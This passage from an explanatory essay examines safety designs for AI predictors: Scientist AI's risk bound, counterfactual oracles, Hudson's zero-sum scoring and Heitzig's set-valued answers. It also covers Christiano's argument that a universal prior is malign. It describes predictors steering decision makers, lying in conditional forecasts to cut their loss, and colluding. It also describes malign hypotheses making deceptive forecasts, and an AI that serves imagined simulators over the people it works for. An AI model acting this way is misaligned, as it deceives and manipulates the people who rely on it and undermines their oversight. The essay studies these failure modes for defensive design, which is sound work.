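probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

To define "dangerous", the designers name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and set a limit on how far the system may raise the event's log-odds. For a probability p, the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), so going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 adds about 2.3. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the safety check raises the log-odds by more than the limit, compared with a system that gives only null predictions. These probabilities come from the posterior, which may be mistaken.

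We can sort all possible predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band while the network's weights are still random. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply the dangerous share of a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band before training, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, then the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could raise the share a billionfold, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out.

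The probability of a dangerous predictor is an average of the shares in the different bands. By definition, no share exceeds C_bad × R_shell, so the average cannot exceed it either. This proof does not use consequence-invariance. The ban on feedback is a reason to expect a small C_bad, and the case for safety depends on arguments about the size of C_bad and R_shell.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a safety check on a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, each through 100 replies that the check wrongly passes. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000. This figure is only an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small because the errors are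 assumed to be independent, and a network's errors often have a common cause. If one predictor in a million in some band had learned that users who sound calm are safe, that one mistake might produce all 10,000 errors, and R_shell would be at least one in a million. In an appendix, they acknowledge a related weakness, which is that dangerous predictors may be much less rare if the harmful errors barely affect the loss.

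The argument for a small C_bad is that no training signal points towards the dangerous predictors. Training could concentrate on them only if danger correlated with something that guides training, such as gradient size. The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it by measurement. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

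Bengio and colleagues also have to assume that deploying the exact posterior behind the safety check would stay within the risk limit. They need this assumption because the check examines one answer at a time, and many answers that each add a little risk could together add a lot. If the assumption were false, successful training would produce a dangerous predictor. The bound also doesn't help if a malign hypothesis dominates the posterior, a worry they address separately.

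The theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or misuse. A self-consistent forecast that leads the team to choose approach B is a single accurate answer and requires no coordinated errors, so the argument for a small R_shell doesn't apply to it. The design is still a specification, because the paper lists what converting ordinary text into labelled records must achieve but gives no algorithm for doing it.

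### Answers about a world without the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their counterfactual oracle on the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a forecast, a company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have stayed correct after publication. A small neural network, trained only on forecasts the public didn't see, learned to predict profits unaffected by forecasts almost perfectly, but its error on the forecasts people read persisted.

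Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues against asking an oracle what will happen "assuming I never learn this answer." People who consult an oracle know they will read its answer, so the premise is false from the start. Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Without a forecast the chance is 0.4, but her investors also read the forecast, and announcing 0.4 lowers the chance to about 0.31. Armstrong had already granted much of this in *Contest*, a call for good questions to ask an oracle, by acknowledging that the answer may be about a world its readers don't live in.

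How much this matters depends on what people want the answer for. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that turn out wrong because somebody acted on them. The research team's main request is similar, since it wants the document it would have produced unaided as a starting point. A self-consistent document would be less useful, because another month of the team's work would add nothing to it. A counterfactual forecast might still lead the team to choose approach B, but if the oracle samples its documents honestly, this would happen about as often as the team would have chosen B anyway.

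The objection is strong in the founder's case, because she wants to know what will happen once everyone has read the answer. Scientist AI's predictor can address her question directly by estimating what would follow from each possible announcement. But several announcements may be self-consistent, meaning that each would prove accurate if made, and something then has to choose between them. Heitzig would replace that choice with probabilities set by a rule fixed in advance.

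The predictor needs evidence about how people react to announcements. Heitzig notes that we see an outcome only for the announcement people actually hear, so the predictor has to extrapolate how they would react to any other. Bengio and colleagues propose staging small cases in which forecasts affect results and adding them to the data. Nobody has shown that what a predictor learns from such small cases would carry over to investors or research teams.

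### Prophecies from a predictor with no model of itself

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (John Maxwell, 2019) describes several ways a predictor could produce a self-fulfilling prophecy even if it has no reward for influence and no model of itself.

Suppose predictor A drafts a story about the future and revises it until it is as plausible as possible. A has no model of itself, but its data show that the team will consult another predictor, B, whose forecasts have always come true. A story in which B's forecast fails is implausible, so A revises B's forecast to match the outcome. The team would react differently to the new forecast, so A then revises the outcome, and continues until the two agree. The finished story contains a self-fulfilling prophecy, even though no reward encouraged one. Maxwell later added a version with beam search, a method that keeps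 many partial stories and discards the least probable. If each story begins with a different answer from B, the search keeps only those in which B's answer comes true.

A predictor that does model itself can also approach a self-consistent answer through a chain of simulations. It simulates a copy of itself, which simulates another copy, until the innermost one runs out of computing power and gives no forecast. In the team's example, the copy above that one would predict 0.3. The next, expecting the team to hear 0.3, would predict 0.35, and those further up would predict 0.375, 0.3875 and so on, approaching the self-consistent answer of 0.4. Users can cause the same drift by asking a question again after every answer. Two predictors that don't model themselves can also cause it if each receives the other's forecasts.

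A predictor can arrive at a self-consistent answer without favouring answers that make the world easier to predict. The chain of simulations, like retraining, follows the team's reactions whether or not they make the outcome easier to predict. The search for the most plausible story is more worrying, because a story is more probable when its forecast leaves little doubt about the outcome. On the question about A and B, such a search could select 0.05 or 0.95 over 0.5 even though no one rewarded the predictor for influencing the outcome.

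In the comments on the post, Maxwell conceded that the revisions might undo each other, so the search would not always settle on a prophecy. Maxwell still expected a good search to tend towards one. Maxwell's proposed remedy resembles Armstrong's. Users would ask what will happen if everyone ignores the forecast and those of any other powerful predictor. If they dislike the answer, they can ask what would happen if they took a particular action.

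Scientist AI prevents part of this. Its predictor treats its own announcement as a value set from outside, which may turn out to be false, so nothing in the model forces the announcement and the outcome to agree. It is also trained to match the posterior, which spreads probability over all the stories, so favoring only the most plausible one would be an error. But predictor B is an ordinary part of the world that A has to model. If B is reliable, a story in which B's forecasts come true is accurate, and A errs only if it overestimates B's reliability. Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for a single predictor and leave deployments with several to future work.

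### Data that earlier predictors helped to produce

A dataset is fixed only within a single training run. Bengio and colleagues allow the next run's data to include what happened after people used the previous predictor, recorded like any other observation. Over many versions, this resembles the monthly retraining in the worked example, where the forecasts drifted to 0.4.

They reply that each run still contains no reward for influence. Today's predictor would not lower its current loss by trying to shape tomorrow's data. Carefully recording the announced forecasts would also make the new data informative. If the dataset shows that 20 percent of teams abandoned their approach after hearing a forecast of 0, and 30 percent did so after hearing 0.2, the next predictor can learn how teams respond to forecasts. Without the announcements, the data would show only that the share had risen.

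The weak point is the choice of which predictor to keep, where developers can reward influence even if the training code doesn't. Suppose a developer gives one version to half of the teams and another version to the rest, then keeps whichever has the smaller error. In the worked example, the version that falsely reports 0 has an average loss of 0.20, and the version that reports the self-consistent 0.4 has a loss of 0.24, so the developer would keep the dishonest one.

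Bengio and colleagues rule out choosing between versions by their error after deployment. This rule is hard to follow, because a record of live forecasts is the most natural evidence of a forecaster's quality. The developer could instead use Armstrong's erasures and compare the two versions only on answers that nobody had read. On those answers, the version reporting 0 would have an average loss of 0.30, and the version reporting 0.4 would have an average loss of 0.22.

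## Removing the choice between self-consistent answers

When the team asks how likely it is to choose approach A, a predictor can answer 5, 50 or 95 percent and be right in each case, because the answer largely determines what the team does. Even if training never rewards influence, something still has to determine which answer the predictor gives.

Heitzig argues that the danger is the predictor's freedom to choose between self-consistent answers, not its influence as such. People consult a predictor so that they can act on its forecasts, and a forecast that didn't affect their actions would be useless to them. But when several answers would each come true if given, the question doesn't determine which one to give, so the predictor chooses between futures on some other basis. A capable system could use that freedom to bring about outcomes it favoured while still predicting perfectly.

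Bengio and colleagues would have code with audited criteria choose between self-consistent answers. Two other proposals go further. Rubi Hudson makes predictors compete so that they gain nothing by steering people towards one decision over another. Heitzig uses a mathematical rule, fixed in advance, to determine the answer.

### One forecast for each decision

A forecast affects the world through what people do after reading it. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) therefore asks for a separate forecast for each decision people might make. The team would ask how likely a sound result is under approach A and under approach B, and then choose, instead of asking which approach it will take. Because each forecast takes the decision as given, it can no longer affect the result.

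These conditional forecasts create a new problem, which Hudson illustrates with an intensive care unit. The unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of dying is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. The best-scoring single forecast is 70 percent, the highest figure that doesn't trigger the extra care, so a performatively optimal predictor gives that forecast and these patients face the 90 percent risk.

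A predictor asked for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, can still lower its expected squared error by lying. Honest forecasts would lead the unit to give the care, and the expected loss would be 0.16. If the predictor instead reports that patients would be even likelier to die with extra care than without it, the unit withholds the care. The forecast of a 90 percent chance of death without extra care is then exactly right, and the expected loss is 0.09. The false forecast is never scored because no one receives the care.

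In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no adjustment to the scoring rule can prevent this with a single forecaster if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. In their example, applied to the research team, approach A leads to a sound result with probability 0.5 and approach B with probability 0.25. Under the logarithmic rule, if the predictor reports both probabilities honestly, the team chooses A and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it reports only 0.2 for A, the team chooses B and the expected score rises to −0.56, because B's outcome is more certain.

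Researchers had found two ways around the theorem before Hudson. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a lone forecaster will be honest if the decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen. But people may refuse to carry out a terrible option because a random draw picked it, and if its chance is tiny, training needs an enormous amount of data. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2020 that a forecaster who recommends an action will recommend the best one if the reward is proportional to the utility that follows. Someone must then measure that utility, which is unobserved in the team's case. This method can also fail if the outcome changes what people value or are able to report.

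### Why zero-sum scoring restores honesty

Hudson asks two predictors the same questions. After the team acts and sees the result, each predictor receives its ordinary score minus the other's, so their final scores add up to zero. If the predictors disagree about an option, the team believes the more favourable forecast. The table applies this method to Othman and Sandholm's numbers.

| Predictor 1 reports | Predictor 2 reports | Team takes | Predictor 1's expected final score |
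|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.5, B 0.25 | A 0.5, B 0.25 | A | 0 |
| A 0.2, B 0.25 | A 0.5, B 0.25 | A | −0.22 |
| A 0.5, B 0.9 | A 0.5, B 0.25 | B | −1.19 |
| A 0.2, B 0.25 | A 0.2, B 0.25 | B | 0 |

A lone predictor gained 0.13 by making A look worse than it was. With a rival present, the same lie loses 0.22, because the team believes the rival and takes A anyway. Luring the team to B wouldn't help either, because results under B are easier for both predictors to forecast, so neither gains an advantage over the other.

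In the last row, both predictors give A a falsely low forecast and neither loses by it. This isn't stable, because either predictor could gain 0.22 by switching to an honest 0.5, which would bring the team back to A. The correction works only if the team believes the more favourable forecast. If it believed the less favourable one, a single false forecast would keep it away from A, and neither predictor could gain by correcting it.

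An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no predictor could raise its expected score by changing its own report. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the option they would have taken had they known the true probabilities, and gets an honest forecast for it. The theorem assumes at least two predictors, a finite list of options and outcomes, and a decision maker who ranks forecasts consistently and sticks to the rule of believing the more favourable one. The most demanding assumption is that every predictor knows the true probabilities under every option. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this result, and infers that such honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

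Nobody has to write down a utility function, because the team can compare the forecasts and decide which it prefers. But the forecasts have to cover what the team cares about. If the team asks only how its document will look on 1 April, the dead end may have the more attractive forecast, even though both predictors are honest. It would do better to ask whether other researchers will still accept the result after two years of checking, although the developers would then have to wait two years to grade the answer.

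The guarantee of honesty covers only the option the team takes. In the example, the predictors could report anything from about 8 to 50 percent for B without penalty. A report below 8 percent is so far off that the rival could claim slightly more than 50 percent, lure the team into choosing B and still score better. If the team wants honest forecasts for other options as well, it can choose at random among those it would be willing to take. It can leave out the terrible options, which it couldn't do with a lone forecaster.

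Conditional forecasts also block influence only over the actions that the options specify. "Take approach A" leaves open which experiment the team runs first, and a forecast could still affect that. The team can search through more detailed options by splitting them in half, asking for forecasts conditional on choosing from each half, and repeating. Ten such comparisons are enough for 1,024 plans. Whole documents are harder to handle because a team that reads one takes arguments, definitions and phrases from it as well as selecting a plan, and no advance list could cover every use the team might make of the text.

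### Experiments with competing predictors

Hudson trained small models in an artificial setting with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random weights supplied the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences read the forecasts and picked an action at random, with better-looking actions more likely to be picked. To provoke steering, Hudson let the training signal pass through this choice, so a model could lower its loss by changing what the decision maker did.

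The first experiment compared three kinds of training. Some models were trained without a remedy. Others competed against an exact copy of themselves. The rest used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, to produce two slightly different forecasts from one model that competed with each other.

Models without a remedy became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker took, because they steered the decision maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility levelled off. Accuracy and utility kept rising under both kinds of competition. The differences from the models without a remedy were statistically significant.

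The second experiment began with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between differing forecasts eliminated this behavior faster than removing the training signal that had rewarded it, and led to higher utility. Its advantage over competition with an exact copy was not statistically significant. The results changed little when Hudson used squared error, averaged the forecasts, or had the decision maker avoid the worse half of the actions.

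This is modest evidence. As Hudson points out, training a model against an exact copy of itself produces almost the same updates as training in which forecasts have no influence, so the comparison mainly confirms that models don't learn to steer when steering isn't rewarded. The decision maker also chose at random, which gives predictors a reason to be honest about more actions than the main theorem covers. None of the experiments used a predictor that plans ahead or reasons about its rival.

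### Unequal, mistaken or colluding predictors

The theorem can fail when one predictor knows more than the other. Suppose both know that A succeeds half the time. Predictor 1 also knows that B succeeds a quarter of the time, but Predictor 2 believes the figure is 5 percent. If both report what they believe, the team takes A, and both expect a score of zero. If Predictor 1 instead reports 51 percent for B, the team takes B, and Predictor 1 still outscores Predictor 2 by 0.08 on average. Predictor 1 therefore has an incentive to steer the team toward the actions its rival knows least about. Hudson speculates that a mild form of this incentive sped up the second experiment, because the predictor with the more accurate forecast for an action gained when the decision maker took that action.

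Two copies of one model would have equal knowledge, but they would also share their mistakes. If both wrongly believe that A succeeds 20 percent of the time, they will honestly say so, the team will take B, and no result will correct them. A shared mistake about the option the team takes is easier to fix, because a copy that adjusts to the results gains an advantage over the other. Competition between copies also doesn't protect against a malign hypothesis, which would have the same weight in both.

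Predictors that care only about their scores can't gain by colluding, because whatever one wins the other loses. Cooperation can even help the team. If the team acts on the average of three or more forecasts, one honest predictor may be unable to outweigh the others' lies. An earlier version of Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) includes a proof that predictors will again be honest if they can form coalitions, because the others can then cooperate to profit at the expense of any predictor whose lie would mislead the team.

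Predictors that want something besides a high score are more worrying. If both favour approach B, they can both report 20 percent for A, and each will still score zero, as it would if both were honest. Their only incentive not to do this is that either could gain 0.22 by changing its report alone. Two copies of one model might not think even that is possible, because each could reason that the other will do whatever it does. Any report that both make scores zero, so on this reasoning neither has an incentive to be honest. Hudson's proof avoids the problem by assuming that each predictor treats its rival's report as fixed.

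### Answering with a set of probabilities

Competition between predictors works best when one decision maker has options that somebody can list. Heitzig's start-up founder doesn't fit this case, because her forecast affects many investors and how hard everyone in the company works. Two competing predictors could still give her a single number, but they would tie at zero on every self-consistent forecast, so their scores would not determine which one she hears.

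In this example, announcing a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 makes that probability correct. However, 0.8 is unstable, because retraining from a slightly different number would move the prediction further away from it. Heitzig proposes that the predictor report a set of probabilities instead, but this leaves open which set it should report.

Requiring the set to contain the founder's chance of success after she hears it is not enough. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always meets this requirement but gives her no information. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 also meet it, so somebody would still have to choose between them.

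Heitzig's stronger condition allows for readers who narrow an answer down. A founder who hears "between 10 and 40 percent" may settle on part of that range and act as if it were the whole answer. Let f(C) be the probability of success after the predictor announces the set C. Then C is strongly self-consistent if

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

In words, C contains the result of acting on any subset of C, and nothing else. However someone reads the answer, the result falls within it, and every number in it results from some reading. The empty set is a subset of every set, and acting on an empty answer is the same as acting without a forecast. Every strongly self-consistent set therefore contains the baseline, which is the founder's 0.4.

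Several sets may meet this condition, but one of them is contained in all the others. Let F(C) be the set of results from acting on the parts of C. Enlarging C removes no parts, so F(C) never loses members. The Knaster–Tarski theorem therefore guarantees that F has a least fixed point, which is the smallest set with F(C) = C.

To prove this, let L be the overlap of all sets C for which F(C) lies inside C. Since L lies inside each of these sets, F(L) does too, so F(L) lies inside L. Applying F again puts F(F(L)) inside F(L), which makes F(L) one of the sets C. L therefore lies inside F(L), and the two are equal.

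Brouwer's theorem requires the reaction to be continuous and shows only that at least one self-consistent number exists. Knaster–Tarski works without continuity and singles out one answer, so the predictor has no choice to make. The rule also doesn't favour high or low probabilities, because asking about failure instead of success would give the mirror-image answer.

For yes-or-no questions, Heitzig also considers requiring the answer to be an interval. Suppose the reaction function is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and that announcing an interval never provokes a reaction outside the range of reactions to the single numbers in it. The answer then runs from the baseline to the value that repeated asking would approach. The research team, asking whether it will abandon its approach, would hear "between 30 and 40 percent", where 30 is the counterfactual oracle's answer and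 40 is the self-consistent one.

### The founder's answer

To work the example through, Heitzig assumes that the founder reacts to the midpoint of the range she hears, but that a wide range unsettles her and pulls her chance of success back towards 0.4. The smallest strongly self-consistent set then builds up in steps:

1. With no answer, her chance is 0.4, so 0.4 belongs to the set.
2. Announcing 0.4 leads to a chance of 0.31, so 0.31 belongs to it as well.
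3. Announcing 0.31 alone leads to 0.23, and announcing 0.31 and 0.4 together leads to 0.27. Both results join the set.
4. Each further round adds the reactions to every combination of the numbers found so far, and the set fills in downwards to 0.1.

The finished set contains every number from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points such as 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40, but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. The steps never reach the optimistic side because the baseline lies below 0.8, the value that separates the pessimistic outcome from the optimistic one. Heitzig therefore offers an even-handed variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and all three self-consistent numbers. This set contains every number from 0.10 to 0.90.

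Neither answer serves the founder well. If she hears that her chance is between 10 and 90 percent, she learns almost nothing to help her decide whether to carry on, and her chance ends up at about 41 percent, roughly where it would have been without a forecast. The smaller set, from 10 to 40 percent, is more informative but does her more harm. By Heitzig's formula, her chance falls to about 22 percent once she hears it. A predictor with no freedom to choose would have nearly halved her chance, although a forecast of 90 percent would have been just as accurate.

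Heitzig leaves open which of the two sets is the better answer, so the designers have to decide. They would at least decide once, in public, before they knew the questions. Heitzig also suggests that a safety check could compare the highest probability of harm in a range with the check's limit. This would make the check more cautious, but with a range as wide as the founder's even-handed one, it would block nearly everything.

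The calculation can also become very large, because each step considers every combination of the numbers found so far. A set can grow from one number to 2, 4, 16 and then 65,536. Intervals avoid this growth for a single probability. Heitzig gives a finite method with guaranteed precision for several quantities at once, but guaranteeing three quantities to within 0.01 requires rounding the answer in about 5.8 billion directions. With these methods, the research team could get a range for the probability that it abandons its approach, but not a set of whole documents.

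### Reactions to answers nobody has announced

A predictor that gives single numbers already has to estimate reactions to forecasts that nobody has heard, and answering with sets adds far more of these. If probabilities are rounded to whole percentages, there are 101 possible single forecasts, 5,151 intervals and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ sets. Even when developers release a range, the data would not show which part of it a reader had privately settled on. The founder might settle on 0.9 while her investors settle on 0.1. Strong self-consistency doesn't cover that case, because f describes everyone's reaction to the same announcement.

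Errors in these estimates can bring back the choice that the rule was meant to remove. In the question about approaches A and B, the self-consistent answers are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. The interval runs from 0.05 to 0.49 if the team would choose A with probability 0.49 without a forecast, and from 0.51 to 0.95 if that probability is 0.51. A predictor that shifted its estimate of the baseline by two percentage points could turn a forecast that favours B into one that favours A. Developers can measure a baseline by sometimes withholding the forecast, as the counterfactual oracle's erasures do, but they would need about 10,000 withheld forecasts to tell 0.49 from 0.51 reliably.

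In Heitzig's safeguard, a network estimates reactions to possible answers, and separate code searches for the least fixed point. Developers grade the network with an ordinary proper scoring rule on what happens after each released answer, and no training signal passes back to it from the search. The network therefore gets no reward for distorting an estimate, but its errors about unreleased answers cannot be corrected because there are no outcomes to compare them with.

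## The argument that a universal prior is malign

None of the remedies described so far reduces the weight of a malign hypothesis, because it predicts as well as the true one until it makes a deceptive prediction. The danger therefore depends on how much weight such hypotheses start with. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that they could have most of the weight under the universal prior, which covers every possible program.

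### A prior over every program

Ray Solomonoff proposed this universal prior in 1964. Imagine a computer that can run any program, and suppose that coin flips supply the program one bit at a time. The flips produce a particular 100-bit program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The universal prior probability of some data x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, write it as

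M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

A program that prints zeros forever may be shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. If it is 20 bits shorter, it has about a million times the prior weight, so after ten zeros the forecast strongly favours another zero. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) uses these two programs to show that the prior depends on the choice of computer. On a machine whose basic instructions include "ten zeros, then ones", the second program could be shorter.

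An equivalent definition, up to a constant factor, averages the forecasts of all computable hypotheses. Each has prior weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If some program could generate the observations, the average includes the true hypothesis and so gives the data at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the true hypothesis gives them. Taking logarithms shows that the predictor's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most K bits, however long the sequence. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives this proof. Chernov and colleagues bound the expected total squared error over all time by K ln 2, or about 0.69K.

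This is a strong guarantee. Suppose a deterministic 1,000-bit program generates a sequence. The predictor's total loss is then at most 1,000 bits, and it loses at least one bit whenever it gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less. This can therefore happen at most 1,000 times, even in a sequence of a trillion bits.

No program can compute the universal prior, so nobody can run the predictor exactly. Sterkenburg shows that any computable predictor must fail to learn some computable sequence, because a program can run that predictor at each step and output whichever bit the predictor assigns the lower probability. Real systems could at best approximate the prior, so Christiano's argument concerns an ideal that theorists use to reason about very capable predictors.

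### One decisive forecast

*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes a bound of this kind as the key justification for using the prior on long sequences of low complexity. The bound limits only the total error, so it doesn't separately limit the error on a single question, such as the research team's request for April's document.

In the earlier example, a malign hypothesis had two thirds of the posterior when the team asked for the document. The predictor gave the true text a third of the probability that the true hypothesis gave it, so its loss was log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits higher. If the true process has a complexity of a million bits, the bound allows more than 600,000 failures of this size, though one is enough to cause harm if the team runs the malicious script.

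Chernov and colleagues state that the universality of the prior rules out useful statements about accuracy at particular moments, but they prove a sharper bound for a predictor that has already seen some data. The predictor's future excess loss is at most the complexity of the true process given those data, plus the complexity of the number of observations so far, plus a constant. For example, if every observation is the same complicated picture, the original bound allows millions of errors, while the new one allows only a few after the first picture.

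The sharper bound still doesn't protect the team, because it easily allows a single decisive failure. Even if the past data reveal the true process completely, the bound includes the complexity of the number of observations, which can be about 40 bits for a record a million bits long, and a constant of unstated size.

A commenter on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) points out that an agent inside a hypothesis could wait as long as it liked before making a false prediction that serves its goals. It could also make false predictions about options that people are unlikely to choose. If the team asks for a forecast for each approach and rejects B because of a false one, nobody observes what B would have produced, so the malign hypothesis loses no weight.

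### Christiano's argument

The argument comes from a blog post, as the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes while disputing it in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* (2024). Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains the argument more fully and adds rough numbers.

The argument begins with the claim that very short programs can describe whole universes. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple fixed rule. The rule takes as few as 6 bytes in some programming languages. Xu allows 8 more for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square, and 2 for an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals and print its contents. The total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The universal prior doesn't penalise slow programs, so this one could run for as long as intelligent life needs to evolve. Nobody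 knows whether such a small pattern would ever produce intelligent life, and Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

The next claim is that some inhabitants of such universes would want to influence people who use the prior. They could study their own physics, discover how simple it is, and realise that events in their universe affect the prior's forecasts. If a civilisation elsewhere relies on those forecasts to decide which program to run, a well-chosen false forecast could lead it to run one that serves the inhabitants' aims.

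Christiano later retold this with humanity as the manipulators, in a comment on *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*. In the story, people discover that a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) with only 22 states generates their universe. They also find that perhaps one civilisation in a million uses Turing machines to define simplicity, and they devote a tiny share of their resources to influencing those civilisations. Even if the chance that they try is only 1 percent, a program that describes them trying needs only about 7 extra bits.

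To gain influence, the inhabitants must first predict well. They simulate universes in which somebody uses the prior for an important decision, and reproduce the data that person sees. For the research team, this would be 200 days of notes. When the team asks for April's document, the inhabitants write one that serves their own purposes. They can't tell which part of their universe the program reads as its output, so Christiano imagines them trying many channels at once, without ever learning whether any of them worked. These channels include star-sized patterns of matter, extremely energetic experiments and a quadrillion cameras.

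The last claim is that this program may be shorter than the true one. The most obvious malign program would copy the true program and add an exception for April, which would make it longer. The program in Christiano's argument instead describes the laws and starting conditions of a universe. The deception follows from what the inhabitants decide to do, so the program contains no exception.

The true program must specify the laws of physics, where in the universe the team's document is, and how to turn the magnetism of a particular hard drive into text. Xu suspects that the last two would be very complicated to specify. But the other universe's inhabitants can arrange for their output to be easy to find.

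Xu uses an invented programming language to show how a roundabout program can be the shortest. Programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks, and one command runs quoted text as ordinary Python. The shortest version of nearly any long program is therefore ordinary Python in quotation marks, run by that command. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, that version would bypass them.

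### Counting the bits

The ratio of two programs' weights depends only on their lengths, as long as both fit the data. If the malign program is d bits shorter than the true one, it has 2ᵈ times the weight.

| Malign program's length compared with the true program's | Malign share of their joint weight |
|---|---|
| 10 bits longer | 1/1025, or about 0.1% |
| The same | 1/2 |
| 5 bits shorter | 32/33, or about 97% |
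| 10 bits shorter | 1024/1025, or about 99.9% |

Five bits is less than one typed character, so a small difference in program length determines whether the team's predictor is nearly always safe or nearly always compromised. The weights of malign programs also add up, so a thousand of them, each 10 bits longer than the true program, would together have about as much weight as the true program.

The true program has to pick out the team's data from everything in the universe. The malign program picks them out from a much smaller collection, because the inhabitants copy only data that somebody will use with this prior for an important decision. Xu calls the resulting advantage the "anthropic update". But the malign program also has to describe a second universe and a place to read its output. It is shorter than the true program if the advantage is greater than the length these descriptions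 add.

Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits the inhabitants, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to interest them. Together these factors are worth 30 to 40 bits. Subtracting them from the 128 bits for the Game of Life universe leaves the malign program at least 88 bits longer, so its weight would be negligible.

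But those two factors leave out that almost every place in a universe contains nobody who is predicting anything, which may be the largest part of the advantage. Pointing to one atom among the roughly 10⁸⁰ in the observable universe takes about 266 bits, while pointing to one of a million important users takes about 20. With that 246-bit advantage, the malign program would now be the shorter one by 118 bits and would have almost all the weight.

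Neither calculation is reliable. The true program might find the team by some landmark instead of counting atoms, and 128 bits may be far too few for a universe with intelligent life. Xu also guesses that it takes at least a million bytes to specify that someone is making an important decision with a particular version of the prior, and the bits needed to specify a second universe would be trivial by comparison. A malign program could therefore be shorter than the true one, but the estimates are too rough to establish that it is.

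Wei Dai's version of the argument, which Wyeth quotes, does not depend on exotic physics. In it, an advanced civilisation simulates worlds like the team's from a universe that has the same laws as the team's but a different starting point. The laws therefore take the same number of bits to describe in both programs. Each program must also specify the starting point and the location of the data, which Dai expects to take roughly as many bits in both cases.

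Wyeth came to take the argument more seriously after noticing that Solomonoff's predictor, unlike a person, does not start with the assumption that predictions about a world are made by something in it, such as a brain or a computer. Under the universal prior, the data might come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust, so the true program needs extra bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to a predictor. A program containing a civilisation that simulates only decision makers gets much of that information automatically. Wyeth finds it unclear whether this program or the true one would be shorter, and lists several further conditions that the simulating civilisation would have to meet.

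### Why am I the one they ask?

Xu suggests that the problem may come from the prior's strange notion of simplicity, which ignores running time. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's essay, argues that the problem is far more general and would threaten any sufficiently powerful AI that is "cartesian", meaning that its hypotheses are directly about its own observations and actions. Each hypothesis then has to explain why the agent observes the world from its particular position.

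Kosoy explains the idea with a fable. A highly intelligent being wakes in a chalk circle with no memories. Seven wizards tell her they have summoned her to save their world from monsters. She wants to help, and soon understands the world well enough to do it. But she can't explain why she is the Holy One everybody consults, rather than a milkmaid or some water in the sea.

She therefore works out which simple universes produce civilisations and what those civilisations tend to want. She concludes that many of them would simulate a world like the wizards' and would concentrate on her point of view so that she decides she is in such a simulation. The laws of the wizards' world give her no reason to believe in a simulation, but a simulation would explain her position in that world. In one ending she serves the simulators' wishes instead of the wizards', and in another she predicts that the simulators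 will soon make the world depart from its apparent laws.

Invented numbers can illustrate how strong this inference could be. Suppose that, before considering her position, she thinks a simulation is a million times less likely than an ordinary world. Suppose also that the Holy One has one in ten of the viewpoints in the simulations, but only one in ten billion in an ordinary world. Learning that she is the Holy One multiplies the odds of a simulation by a billion, making a simulation a thousand times more likely than an ordinary world.

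A predictor that people consult about decisive questions is in her position. According to Kosoy, the attack requires only a preference for simple explanations, Cartesian hypotheses, and enough reasoning power to infer what other civilisations are like. Any powerful learner needs a preference for simple explanations, so Kosoy expects the problem to extend to neural networks and to priors that penalise slow programs. Keeping the AI too weak to reason about other universes would be dangerous, because the protection would disappear as the AI improved.

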